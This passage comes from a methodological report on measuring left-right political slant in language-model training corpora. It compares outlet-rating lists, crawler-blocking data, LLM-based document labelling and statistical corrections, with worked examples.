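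Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, scored domains by who shares links to them. They matched about half a million Twitter accounts to American voter records and compared how many registered Democrats and Republicans had shared each domain. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, did the same with over 1.5 million accounts and links from 2011 to 2022. Their formula is

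score = (r − d) / (r + d)

where r is the share of Republican users who linked to the domain and d is the share of Democratic users. If 3% of Republicans and 1% of Democrats linked to a site, it scores 0.02 / 0.04 = 0.5. The scores run from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans) and cover 129,000 domains, including shops and government sites that no media critic would rate.

An audience score describes a site's readers and only indirectly its text. A local news site in Boston, wickedlocal.com, scores −0.387, and one in Oklahoma City, news9.com, scores 0.297. Part of that gap probably reflects where their readers live. Yang and colleagues warn that a score of zero doesn't mean neutral. In their data, Democrats shared 74.9 different domains on average and Republicans 54.5. If that were the only difference between the parties, every domain would score (54.5 − 74.9) / (54.5 + 74.9), or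 about −0.16. CNN's score of −0.132 is slightly to the right of that baseline.

The two kinds of list agree only moderately. Yang and colleagues found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with MBFC's ratings across 2,986 domains and 0.74 with AllSides' across 189, but at least 0.92 with three other sets of scores that also came from social media audiences. Researchers also have to choose the scores at which a site counts as left or right. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) uses cut-offs of −0.33 and 0.33, where one party is about twice as likely as the other to share a site. Other researchers use −0.5 and 0.5, where one party is three times as likely to share it. The Boston site counts as left under the first rule and as balanced under the second.

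### How the choices change the result

The table describes an invented corpus of 10,000 pages and 5 million tokens.

| Source | Pages | Tokens | Editorial list | Audience list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper | 400 | 400,000 | Left | Left |
| City newspaper | 300 | 150,000 | Neutral | Left |
| Conservative magazine | 100 | 300,000 | Right | Right |
| Conservative news site | 200 | 100,000 | Right | Right |
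| Church website | 400 | 200,000 | Unrated | Right |
| All other sites | 8,600 | 3,850,000 | Unrated | Unrated |

The left-to-right ratio depends on both the list and the unit.

| Unit counted | Editorial list | Audience list |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets | 1 / 2 = 0.50 | 2 / 3 = 0.67 |
| Pages | 400 / 300 = 1.33 | 700 / 700 = 1.00 |
| Tokens | 400,000 / 400,000 = 1.00 | 550,000 / 600,000 = 0.92 |

Counting outlets gives a small website as much weight as a national newspaper. Tokens are usually the best unit for a training corpus, because a model makes one prediction per token.

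Unrated domains cause a larger problem. On the editorial list, right-leaning outlets supply 400,000 tokens, which is 8% of all tokens, 42% of tokens from rated outlets, and 50% of tokens from outlets rated left or right. If the city newspaper blocks the crawler, the right-leaning share of rated tokens rises from 42% to 50%, although the right-leaning text in the corpus hasn't changed.

Most domains in real corpora are unrated. *The Rise of AI Search* reports that MBFC's ratings covered 20.8% of ordinary search results, even though search engines favour established sites. MBFC's list is equivalent to about 0.03% of the 33.1 million domains in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive, although a news outlet has far more pages than the average domain. An audit can put unrated domains in their own category, as *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* does, to show how much text the ratings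 leave out.

### Which outlets block AI crawlers

The mix of sources in a corpus depends partly on which websites allow crawlers. A website's owner can ask particular crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt, though compliance is voluntary. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected these files from the million most-visited websites in September 2025. Of these sites, 10.6% blocked GPTBot, which gathers training data for OpenAI, and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler.

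News outlets block much more often. Of 3,668 outlets with MBFC ratings, 34.2% blocked GPTBot. Each percentage in the table is a share of the outlets in that row.

| MBFC rating | Outlets that block GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti repeated the analysis on about 15,200 domains with Robertson and colleagues' audience scores, using cut-offs of −0.5 and 0.5. Among balanced domains, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those on the left and 7.0% of those on the right. Balanced sources block more under both lists, but the large difference between left and right appears only with MBFC's ratings. The second list contains many sites that aren't news outlets, and its wide middle category includes sources with a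 moderately partisan audience.

The pattern is recent. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar gap for Common Crawl's crawler in 2025, but in September 2022 only 2.6% of balanced domains and 3.0% of partisan ones blocked it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) supports the finding on accuracy with a different set of websites. It reports that 60.0% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. These figures apparently cover only sites with a robots.txt file.

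In February 2026, PSG Consulting published an analysis by Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm in Washington. PSG had commissioned the analysis, according to Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI*. PSG's announcement, *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026), describes a test of whether 27 AI crawlers could access 153 American news and political outlets, again classified by MBFC's ratings. Far-right sites were nearly 80% accessible and centre-left ones less than 40%. The median centre-left outlet blocked all seven of the most important crawlers, while the median conservative outlet blocked none of them.

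PSG Consulting concludes that the text available for training is skewed towards conservative and less accurate sources. But its announcement doesn't define "accessible" or count the pages or tokens in Common Crawl or any other corpus. The results are evidence about which outlets allow crawlers, so a corpus could still contain more text from the left. The centre-left figure also seems to conflict with Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's finding that neutral outlets block the most. Both could be right if Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's neutral group includes the outlets that MBFC calls centre-left, but they don't explain how they merged MBFC's categories.

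Blocking a crawler also doesn't remove text it collected earlier. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu documents from popular domains and found that over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that blocked Common Crawl by August 2025. An investigation by *The Atlantic* found millions of articles from major news organisations in Common Crawl's archives, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Some publishers now want the old copies deleted. A letter from their trade association in April 2026 listed 20 publishers that had opted out, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026).

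Licensing also affects which text a developer can train on. The *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, for example, let in OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others, so the text that OpenAI can train on may have a different slant from a public corpus of the same date.

### Partisan sources in FineWeb

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also measured what ended up in a corpus by comparing the first FineWeb release from 2020 with one from 2025, each containing over 170 billion tokens.

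| Source of the tokens | Ratings used | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High factual reporting | MBFC | 0.46% | 0.26% |
| Hyperpartisan right | MBFC | 19.3% | 24.8% |
| Hyperpartisan left | MBFC | 18.9% | 22.4% |
| Hyperpartisan, both sides | Audience scores | 27.7% | 31.0% |

The paper doesn't state the denominator for any of these shares. The hyperpartisan figures are probably shares of the tokens from rated domains. If they were shares of all tokens, almost half of the 2025 release would come from hyperpartisan outlets, which is very unlikely. The figures for high factual reporting look more like shares of the whole corpus, since outlets with that rating surely supply more than 0.26% of news text.

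The ratio of the left share to the right share doesn't depend on the denominator, as long as both shares have the same one. It fell from 18.9 / 19.3 = 0.98 in 2020 to 22.4 / 24.8 = 0.90 in 2025. By this measure, hyperpartisan text in FineWeb was almost evenly divided and moved slightly to the right.

Blocking is a plausible explanation for the rise in hyperpartisan text, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that it was the cause. If balanced domains had supplied 15% less text in 2025 and hyperpartisan domains as much as before, the hyperpartisan share under the audience scores would have risen from 27.7% to 31.0%. Common Crawl may also have changed which sites it visits most.

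The size of the change is also uncertain. In their discussion, the researchers report that the share of hyperpartisan text grew by 54.6% on the left and 43.5% on the right between the periods before and after 2023. Increases that large would raise a 27.7% share to about 40% or more, not to the reported 31.0%. The two sets of figures cover different periods, but the researchers don't reconcile them.

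A different outlet list gives a very different result. In RefinedWeb and Dolma 3, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 of the most-visited American news outlets, including only documents that their classifier had labelled left or right. They labelled an outlet left if people had rated more of its articles left than right, and right otherwise, ignoring neutral articles. This gave 74 left outlets and 20 right ones.

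Left outlets supplied 1.34% of all RefinedWeb documents and right outlets 0.22%, a ratio of about 6. In Dolma 3 the figures were 1.09% and 0.20%, a ratio of about 5.5. Much of this gap arises because the list has 74 left outlets and 20 right ones, which would produce a ratio of 3.7 even if every outlet supplied the same number of documents. The average left outlet supplied only about one and a half times as many documents as the average right one. Ceron and colleagues present the count as support for the left skew they found by labelling individual documents, but the two results aren't independent, because the same classifier was used to select which documents to count.

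### The words that partisan sources use

To find out what partisan sources add to FineWeb, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used the audience scores to sort domains in a 2025 release into hyperpartisan left, hyperpartisan right and balanced groups. They sampled five million sentences from each group. For each partisan group, they then used a chi-squared test to identify pairs of words that occurred in the same sentence more often than in the balanced group.

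The pairs on the left included "climate" and "change", "union" and "workers", and "women" and "abortion". Those on the right included "President" and "Trump", "Jesus" and "God", and "pro" and "life". Some other pairs, such as "Fox" and "News" on the right and "student" and "Yale" on the left, probably identify particular websites. Most of the rest name a subject and would look the same whatever view the sentence expressed, so the test is subject to topic confounding.

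Bouchaud and Ramaciotti got more informative results by choosing one word and looking at which words appeared with it. "Immigrant" appeared with "detention" and "Republicans" in left-wing text and with "illegal" and "Trump" in right-wing text, while "border" appeared with it in both. "Transgender" appeared with "rights" in left-wing text and with "children" and "school" in right-wing text. These pairs suggest that including more hyperpartisan text in a model's training data would change the contexts in which words like these appear, although the researchers didn't train a model on such data.

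### Counting pages from a propaganda network

Matching web addresses works best when a researcher is looking for a known publisher and doesn't need a left-right scale. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Common Crawl for the English-language site of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. The archive held 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site's robots.txt file and published list of pages make it easy to crawl.

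Forty thousand pages would be about 0.002% of the 2.16 billion that Common Crawl collected in its October 2026 crawl alone. DFRLab argues that the pages will still almost certainly affect what future models write about Russian foreign policy. They could make up a much larger share of the text on a narrow subject that few other sites cover, but DFRLab doesn't measure that share.

DFRLab also found that Common Crawl had indexed many pages from Glassbridge, a network that spreads Chinese state media, but the pages DFRLab checked contained no article text. The sites load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run. A page count can therefore mislead because it would include these empty pages, which a token count would leave out.

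A particular model may also not be trained on all the text in the archive. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a Russian site called Reliable Russian News, but DFRLab couldn't get Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, to reproduce any of the site's articles. The same model completed an article from the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, and Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. Failure to reproduce a text is weak evidence that it was missing from training, because models memorise only some of their training text.

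### What outlet labels miss

Most blogs have no rating, so audits either leave out their text or count it as neutral. A large forum gets one audience score for its whole domain, so a socialist's post on Reddit and a conservative's reply are scored the same. Ordinary people write about politics on blogs and forums, so an audit limited to rated news outlets measures mainly professional writing.

Outlet labels also treat copied text inconsistently. The same news agency story can count as left on one newspaper's site and right on another's. After deduplication, its label depends on which site's copy was kept. A list of official domains will miss propaganda that other sites have republished. In one open corpus, most of the state-written text that researchers have found was outside official domains.

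Articles within a single outlet also vary a great deal. For *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (2026), Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues collected 3.27 million articles that about 100 leading American outlets published in 2019. Only 1.05 million covered politics or public affairs, but an outlet label applies to all 3.27 million.

Even among the political articles, about 70% of the variation in slant was within outlets and 30% was between them. The economists based these figures on ratings by two experts and corrected for disagreement between them. The experts saw each article's text and title but not its publisher. At both the *New York Times* and Fox News, at least half of the articles were neutral or leaned against the outlet's usual side.

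Braghieri and colleagues' figure is hard to reconcile with the 3.11% disagreement between article and outlet labels that Volf and Simko cite. The Braghieri figure is probably the better guide to a web corpus, because the raters judged randomly chosen articles without knowing the source.

Variation within outlets matters less if a corpus contains a representative sample of each outlet's articles, because the errors then largely cancel out. When Braghieri and colleagues averaged their article scores by outlet, the averages correlated at 0.87 with an established set of outlet scores. But corpus developers don't sample articles at random. Opinion pieces and national news were much more slanted than local or international news, and a quality filter may well keep more of one kind than another. A newspaper's label would stay the same even if a filter removed all of its opinion columns.

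## Audits that label individual documents

An auditor can have a language model read a sample of the documents and label each one, rather than rely on publishers' reputations. This also covers the blogs, forums and charity sites that outlet lists leave out. Ceron and colleagues did this in 2025 for the data behind the Olmo 2 models. Their 2026 revision covers six datasets, including Dolma 3, RefinedWeb and The Pile. They found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, but the size of the gap depends on labeling error rates that they didn't measure on ordinary web text.

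### Drawing the sample

Each sample had to be random, and the corpora are too large to shuffle. The researchers used reservoir sampling, which needs only one pass through the data. To draw N documents, the program first keeps the first N it reads. When it reaches document number k, it keeps that document with probability N/k and, if it does, discards one of the N it already holds at random. Document k then survives the arrival of the next one with probability k/(k+1), the one after that with probability (k+1)/(k+2), and so on. In a corpus of M documents, the product is

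N/k × k/(k+1) × (k+1)/(k+2) × … × (M−1)/M = N/M

so every document has the same chance of ending up in the sample, wherever it sits in the corpus.

The researchers left out code and documents in languages other than English. Their shares are therefore percentages of non-code English text, and political text makes up a smaller share of the full training data. To check the method, they drew two samples from Dolma, the pretraining corpus of Olmo 2, both large enough that sampling error is a minor problem. The rater labelled 4.1% of documents left and 1.5% right in the sample of 100,000, and 4.3% and 1.6% in the sample of 200,000.

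### The rater and the texts used to test it

In 2025, the researchers compared three large language models and several prompts on 900 news articles, split equally among left, right and neutral. Accuracy ranged from 0.67 to 0.76. The best performer was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, which they ran in compressed form to save computing. Smaller models they had trained on labelled articles scored roughly 15 points lower on unfamiliar documents. The 2026 revision instead uses two language models as the rater.

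The main test set contains 4,434 articles that 110 American outlets published in 2019. It comes from a research project by Braghieri and colleagues, whose raters placed each article on a seven-point scale. In the current version of that project, the two experts' ratings correlated at only 0.56. In the 6% of cases where the experts disagreed about the direction of the slant, a research assistant replaced one of their ratings, which raised the correlation to 0.72. No rater could match such noisy labels perfectly. The experts read the articles in order of publication to take account of the news at the time, which is rarely possible with undated web pages.

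The prompt for the language models and the guide for the human raters both count issue coverage as slant. Braghieri and colleagues define issue coverage as disproportionate emphasis on issues that matter to one party's base. An article about a mass shooting can therefore count as left even if it takes no position on gun laws. If the model and the raters both label an article left because of its subject, their agreement raises the model's score, so the test can't detect topic confounding that they share.

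The second test set has 200 documents from the pretraining data itself. The researchers picked documents similar in content to statements about eight policy issues, and two master's students marked whether each document supported or opposed each policy. Their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.59 and ranged from 0.39 for economic policy to 0.81 for migration. The 2025 version kept 171 of the documents instead of 145, and in that version the Llama rater had an F1 of 0.82 on the leanings derived from these stances.

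This set comes from an appropriate source, but it has no neutral pages and no documents that mix left and right positions. Volf and Simko point out that documents with mixed positions might need a "mixed" label. The rater has to give each such document in the corpus a single label.

The 2025 version also tested the Llama rater on two sets of 600 congressional speeches, a third of them left, a third moderately right and a third extremely right. In both sets, the rater labelled 13% of the right-wing speeches as left. It labelled 15% of the left-wing speeches as right in one set and 5% in the other. These sets contain no neutral speeches either, so the news articles are the only test of how often the rater labels a text as slanted when people judge it neutral.

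### Shares and ratios

The table gives the results for the four Olmo 2 datasets from 2025 and for Dolma 3 from the revision. Dolmino is Olmo 2's midtraining text, and the last two Olmo 2 datasets are for post-training.

| Dataset | Documents labelled | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma (2025) | 299,915 | 4.26% | 1.55% | 2.75 |
| Dolmino (2025) | 200,000 | 5.27% | 1.69% | 3.12 |
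| Example dialogues (2025) | 193,447 | 1.48% | 0.13% | 11.8 |
| Preferred and rejected answers (2025) | 313,609 | 1.85% | 0.29% | 6.30 |
| Dolma 3 (2026) | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |

In the revision, the ratio for example dialogues is 6.28. In both versions, the dialogues are much more lopsided than the pretraining text. They also contain less politics. In 2025, the rater flagged 1.6% of the dialogues as left or right, compared with 5.8% of Dolma. The ratio of 11.8 is based on 242 right-leaning documents.

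A change of rater could account for about half of the fall in the left-to-right ratio from 2.75 in Dolma to 1.77 in Dolma 3. On the news articles, the Llama rater used for Dolma found 66% of the left documents and 66% of the right ones. The new rater found 59% of the left and 75% of the right, so it makes any corpus look further right than the old one did. If these recall figures held for web text, the corrected ratio for Dolma 3 would be 1.77 × 75/59, or about 2.2.

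The revision gives exactly the same numbers of left and right documents for RefinedWeb and The Pile as an earlier version that used the Llama rater. Two raters would almost certainly disagree on some documents, so the researchers probably carried the old counts over. If so, any difference between either corpus and Dolma 3 could come partly from the change of rater.

### Where the political documents come from and what they discuss

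Blogs are the largest source of political text in the Olmo 2 data, and BlogSpot and WordPress supplied more of it than any other domains. Among the 25 largest sources, blogs accounted for 17% of the right-leaning documents in Dolma and 12% of the left-leaning ones, while news outlets accounted for 7% and 11%, respectively. The *Guardian* and HuffPost were the main news sources on the left. On the right, older publications such as *National Review* and the *Telegraph* supplied less than online communities and newer sites such as FreeRepublic and Townhall.

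The contrast was greater in Dolmino, which its developers had filtered more strictly for quality. News outlets made up 14% of its left-leaning documents but 1% of its right-leaning ones, which came almost entirely from blogs. The right-wing sources also included Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research, a Christian organisation that rejects evolution.

To find the topics, the researchers used a program to group documents with similar content and a language model to name the groups. Climate change was among the ten largest topics in all four datasets. Religion and reproductive rights were common in the pretraining text, and LGBTQ+ rights were common in every dataset except Dolmino, where they ranked twelfth. The post-training data had more topics about how people should treat each other, such as gender equality, inclusive education and restrictions on hate speech.

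The right-leaning and left-leaning documents often covered the same topics. On climate, the right-leaning documents stressed economic stability, national sovereignty and doubts about rapid regulation, while the left-leaning ones stressed urgency, scientific authority and systemic change. On Christianity, the right-leaning documents defended biblical authority and a conservative moral order, while the left-leaning ones criticised abuses by churches and argued for reform or secular ethics. On animals and food, the right-leaning documents discussed personal responsibility and conservation through markets, while the left-leaning ones discussed suffering, ecological damage and plant-based diets.

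These descriptions come from another language model, which summarised the first 300 tokens of up to 300 documents per group. Some groups were tiny; the summary of right-leaning views on climate in the example dialogues covers eight documents. Still, the contrasts are about opinions, so the rater's labels reflect more than subject matter.

### What the labelled documents look like

The 2025 version prints the opening lines of five documents per label from each dataset, and some of the labels are hard to defend. The "left" examples from Dolma include a speech thanking the organisers of a bloggers' event. One of the "right" examples mocks Pennsylvania's governor for spending time on naming an official state firearm. Another "right" example reports that a Nigerian group has endorsed President Muhammadu Buhari, an endorsement with no obvious place on a scale of American parties.

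Some labels in the post-training data seem to depend on subject matter. The rater labelled as "right" a short biography of a Republican state senator and a reading-exercise answer that only repeats what a passage said about Donald Trump's view of tariffs. Three of the ten "left" examples are refusals by a chatbot. In one, the chatbot declines to write something demeaning about a gender and recommends respect and equality. Post-training data contains many refusals, so they could explain part of its high ratio. An auditor could test this by removing the refusals and recounting.

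The documents labelled "neutral" are more worrying. The ten examples from Dolma and Dolmino include a column by the conservative economist Thomas Sowell against government spending, an editorial against a higher minimum wage, a Republican senator's attack on the Biden administration, and an essay in favour of antisemitism. None of the ten is clearly left-wing. The researchers describe the examples as random, but they probably aren't typical. If they were, the rater would be labelling a great deal of right-wing text as neutral. When the team grouped 10,000 neutral documents by topic, most were about subjects such as travel, video games, health and mathematics, so five random documents should rarely include this much politics. The neutral documents in Dolmino also included a plain definition of climate change, so the rater doesn't label every page on that subject left.

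### How false flags change the ratio

The rater flagged 28,456 of the 473,837 documents from Dolma 3, about 18,180 as left and 10,270 as right. On the news articles, it wrongly flagged 14% of those that people had called neutral. At least 445,000 of the Dolma 3 documents are presumably neutral, so the same rate would produce about 62,000 false flags, more than twice the total number of flags. The false-flag rate on web text must therefore be much lower than on news, at most about 6% even if every flag is wrong.

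The rater's error rate should be lower on neutral web pages than on neutral news articles, because the articles are about politics and public affairs and most of the web pages are not. Nobody knows how much lower. If a tenth of the neutral web pages resemble neutral political news and the rater never errs on the others, their overall error rate would be 1.4%. The test set from the pretraining data can't be used to measure this rate because it has no neutral documents.

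Even a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 4,500 false flags, and the true left-to-right ratio would depend on how many were labeled left and how many right. If all were labeled left, the corrected ratio would be (18,180 − 4,500) / 10,270, or about 1.3. If all were labeled right, it would be 18,180 / (10,270 − 4,500), or about 3.1. The last column of the table also corrects for the recall of 59% and 75% on news articles.

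| False flags in Dolma 3 | Ratio if recall is equal | Ratio with recall of 59% (left) and 75% (right) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 1% of neutral documents, all flagged left | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 1%, half left and half right | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 1%, all flagged right | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Ceron and colleagues report an interval of 1.73 to 1.82 around their ratio of 1.77. The usual formula for chance variation between samples gives nearly the same result:

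1.77 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/18,180 + 1/10,270)) = 1.73 to 1.81

The interval therefore reflects only sampling error, which is how much the ratio would vary if the same rater labelled another random sample and made the same kinds of mistakes. The range the table gives for labelling errors is about 30 times as wide.

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every row. For the two sides to be equal, false left labels would have to outnumber false right labels by about 7,900, or 1.8% of the neutral documents. That is possible but would take a fairly one-sided rater, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. The Llama rater did make this kind of error on news, where it labelled 14.1% of neutral articles left.

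### Correcting the shares with hand labels

Three methods can correct the rater's shares using documents that people have labelled. The oldest, confusion-matrix adjustment, is the correction for recall and false positives, extended to three labels. The measured share of left documents is

measured left = left × P(left label if left) + right × P(left label if right) + neutral × P(left label if neutral)

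A similar equation holds for the measured right share, and the three true shares add up to 100%, so an auditor can solve for the true shares.

This correction works only if the error rates are right for the corpus. If an auditor applied the Llama rater's rates from the news articles (66% recall for left documents and 14.1% false left labels) to Dolma, and for simplicity treated all other documents like neutral ones, the corrected left share would be (4.3 − 14.1) / (66 − 14.1), or about −19%. A negative share is obviously wrong, but a lower error rate from another unsuitable test set could produce a wrong answer that looks reasonable.

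Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose a method that doesn't need to assume anything about the rater's errors. They call it design-based supervised learning. The researcher chooses documents from the corpus itself for experts to label, using a known probability π for each document that must be above zero. Each document then gets a corrected value:

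corrected value = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here g is the prediction from the rater's label, Y is the expert's label (1 for left, 0 for anything else), and R is 1 if an expert labelled the document and 0 if not. The average of the corrected values estimates the true share. For a document without an expert label, the second part is zero, so the corrected value is just the prediction. An expert-labelled document also represents similar documents that no expert read, so the formula multiplies the rater's error on it by 1/π.

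In an invented sample of 100,000 documents, the rater labels 4,000 left. Experts read 1,000 of these and 2,000 of the other 96,000. For simplicity, g is the rater's own label.

| | Rater's label: left | Rater's label: not left |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4,000 | 96,000 |
| Read by experts | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| π | 1/4 | 1/48 |
| Rater's errors among those read | 300 | 20 |
| Correction | −300 × 4 = −1,200 | +20 × 48 = +960 |

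The corrected number is 4,000 − 1,200 + 960 = 3,760, or 3.76%. The 95% interval is about 3.3% to 4.2%. If the experts had instead read 3,000 documents chosen at random and the auditor had ignored the rater, the interval would have been about 3.1% to 4.4%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 20 left-leaning documents that the rater missed, because each represents 48 documents. A web audit should therefore spend much of its labelling budget on pages that the rater labels neutral.

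Egami and colleagues also simulated an analysis using uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 40% of the time. The simulation estimated how a label depends on other features of a document, which is harder than estimating a share. In both cases, though, intervals can miss the true value because adding documents narrows them without removing the rater's errors.

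Their method excludes cases where the documents of interest aren't available when the experts are labelling. This isn't a problem for an open corpus such as Dolma 3, because an auditor can take the pages to label by hand from the corpus itself.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses nearly the same correction. In its simplest form, it takes the rater's average over all documents and adds the average of the expert's label minus the rater's label in a random sample. Suppose the rater labels 3.84% of the corpus left. In a random sample of hand-labelled pages, the rater labels 4.0% left and the expert labels 3.5% left. The corrected share is 3.84 + (3.5 − 4.0) = 3.34%. The formula above gives the same estimate when π is the same for every document and g is the rater's label. For a left-to-right ratio, the auditor corrects the two shares separately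 and divides one by the other.

All three methods treat the human labels as correct, but the master's students agreed only moderately about stances, and both experts who rated the news articles described themselves as weakly liberal. Braghieri and colleagues were partly reassured by a comparison with Ad Fontes Media, which has one person from the left, one from the centre and one from the right rate each article. Across 512 articles, its ratings correlated at 0.83 with the scores of a language model that had learned from the experts. But a correlation can't show whether the experts put the neutral point in the right place. If the labelling guide counts issue coverage as slant, the corrected share will include it too.

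### Labelling billions of documents

The rater takes about one GPU-day (one graphics processor running for a day) to label 100,000 documents, so the Dolma 3 sample took roughly five GPU-days. Labelling all 9.7 billion web documents left in Dolma 3 after deduplication would take about 97,000 GPU-days, or more than three months on 1,000 processors.

An auditor estimating an overall share does not need to label every document, because a sample of a few hundred thousand makes chance errors much smaller than labelling errors. But samples become too small when an auditor compares views within narrow topics. If guns account for 1% of the flagged documents in the Dolma 3 sample, only about 285 documents are about guns. With the same ratio of 1.77, the interval from chance alone would be 1.4 to 2.3.

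A developer who wants to remove or reweight political documents needs a label for every document. To label pages for FineWeb-Edu, the FineWeb team had a large language model score a sample, trained a small classifier to reproduce those scores, and ran the classifier on the whole corpus. A slant audit could do the same, and because its classifier would learn from web pages, it would avoid the domain shift that hurts classifiers trained on news.

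But the small classifier would learn the large model's mistakes as well as its correct labels. If the large model labels refusals as left-leaning, the small one will too. It would also make mistakes of its own, and it would have few right-leaning documents to learn from, since they make up about 2% of the corpus.

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by using the small classifier only to choose pages. The classifier estimates a rough probability that each page is political, and the auditor samples likely pages at a higher rate. The large model and the experts then label the sampled pages. Egami and colleagues' correction allows for unequal sampling rates as long as the auditor records them and gives every page some chance of selection. This would produce many more political documents than a uniform sample for the same cost.

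Expert labels can also improve the large model itself. Braghieri and colleagues started from Google's Gemma 3, whose scores for news articles had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the experts' ratings. After they trained it on 3,033 expert-rated articles, the correlation on new articles was 0.71. They also removed advertisements and captions and replaced the outlet's name in the text, so that the model couldn't guess the slant from it. The improvement applies to news from the same outlets and year, and a web audit would need its own labelled web pages for a similar improvement.

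### Documents, tokens and repeated text

Ceron and colleagues calculated their ratios from document counts, so a two-line comment counts as much as a long essay. Political documents in the 2025 data averaged 778 tokens in Dolma and 1,757 in Dolmino. Neutral documents tended to be shorter, so political documents make up a larger share of the tokens than of the documents.

The ratio also changes if one side's documents are longer or if the best pages are repeated during mixing. The table starts with the measured shares in Dolma 3, scaled to 10,000 documents, and adds invented lengths and repetition rates.

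| What the auditor counts | Left | Right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 384 | 217 | 1.77 |
| Tokens, at 800 per left document and 1,000 per right | 307,200 | 217,000 | 1.42 |
| Tokens in training, with left text repeated 2 times and right text 1.5 times | 614,400 | 325,500 | 1.89 |

Accounting for documents' actual lengths and repetition rates could raise or lower the ratio. Repetition may favor one side, because it depends on a quality score, and in the Olmo 2 data right-leaning text came more from blogs while left-leaning text came more from news outlets. The ratio rose from 2.75 in Dolma to 3.12 in the more strictly filtered Dolmino. An auditor can weight documents correctly by sampling by token from the final training mixture, or by recording each document's length and number of repetitions.

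A few very long documents can dominate a token count. A single left-leaning book of 150,000 tokens would outweigh 150 right-leaning blog posts of 900 tokens each. Reporting both document and token counts shows whether this has happened.

### Why source and document audits disagree

Audits that label sources have produced ratios both above and below the one from labelling documents.

| Audit | What it counts | Left-to-right ratio |
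|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, FineWeb (2025) | Tokens from hyperpartisan outlets | 0.90 |
| Ceron and colleagues, Dolma 3, by document | All sampled documents that the rater flagged | 1.77 |
| Ceron and colleagues, Dolma 3, by outlet | Documents from 74 left and 20 right outlets | 5.5 |

FineWeb and Dolma 3 are different corpora, but both come mostly from Common Crawl, so differences in method probably explain most of the spread. One cause is that the methods cover different sets of sites. The 94 outlets in Ceron and colleagues' check supplied 1.29% of the Dolma 3 documents, while the rater flagged 6.0%, so at least three quarters of the flagged documents came from other sites. Many of these sites were probably blogs, which made up a larger share of the right-leaning text than of the left-leaning text in the Olmo 2 data.

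The mix of articles within each outlet also matters. Suppose left outlets supply 5,500 articles and right outlets 1,000, a ratio of 5.5. In each left outlet, 30% of the articles lean left, 10% lean right and the rest are neutral. In each right outlet, the left and right percentages are swapped. There are then 1,650 + 100 = 1,750 left-leaning articles and 550 + 300 = 850 right-leaning ones, so the ratio by document is only 2.1, even though every label is correct. These percentages are invented, but Braghieri and colleagues found that about 70% of the variation in slant is within outlets, which makes a large gap between the two ratios plausible.

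The choice of categories can shift a source audit's result in the other direction. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted only hyperpartisan outlets, which leaves out mildly left newspapers that publish a great deal. Ceron and colleagues ignored neutral articles when they labelled outlets, so all the articles in a mostly neutral city newspaper could count as left.

The outlet check and the document labels share a classifier, and both also depend on the same collection of news articles. The outlets' labels come from that collection, and the team used it to choose the rater. If the people who rated those articles tended to see neutral news as left, more outlets would be labelled left, and the team would favour a rater with the same tendency. The paper also describes the count in one place as covering only flagged documents and in another as covering all documents. If it covers all of them, the count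 doesn't depend on the rater but includes sports reports and weather forecasts.

A more independent check would compare the rater's average label for each outlet with another organisation's rating of that outlet, counting every document from the outlet whatever its label. This would still not cover the blogs and forums that supply much of the political text, which can only be checked by hand-labelling a random sample of their pages.

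## Correlations between corpus and model

Three research teams have tested whether the slant of a corpus predicts the opinions of a model trained on it. They scored corpora and models on the same political questions and correlated the scores. Most correlations are positive, and some are very high. But each team used few questions. The corpora are also so similar that a high correlation doesn't show which text the model learned its opinions from, or whether it learned them from the corpus at all.

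### Eight policy issues

Ceron and colleagues compared corpora and models on eight policy issues. The models responded to 239 statements from European voting advice websites. The researchers measured a model's stance on each issue by how consistently its answers supported or opposed the policy.

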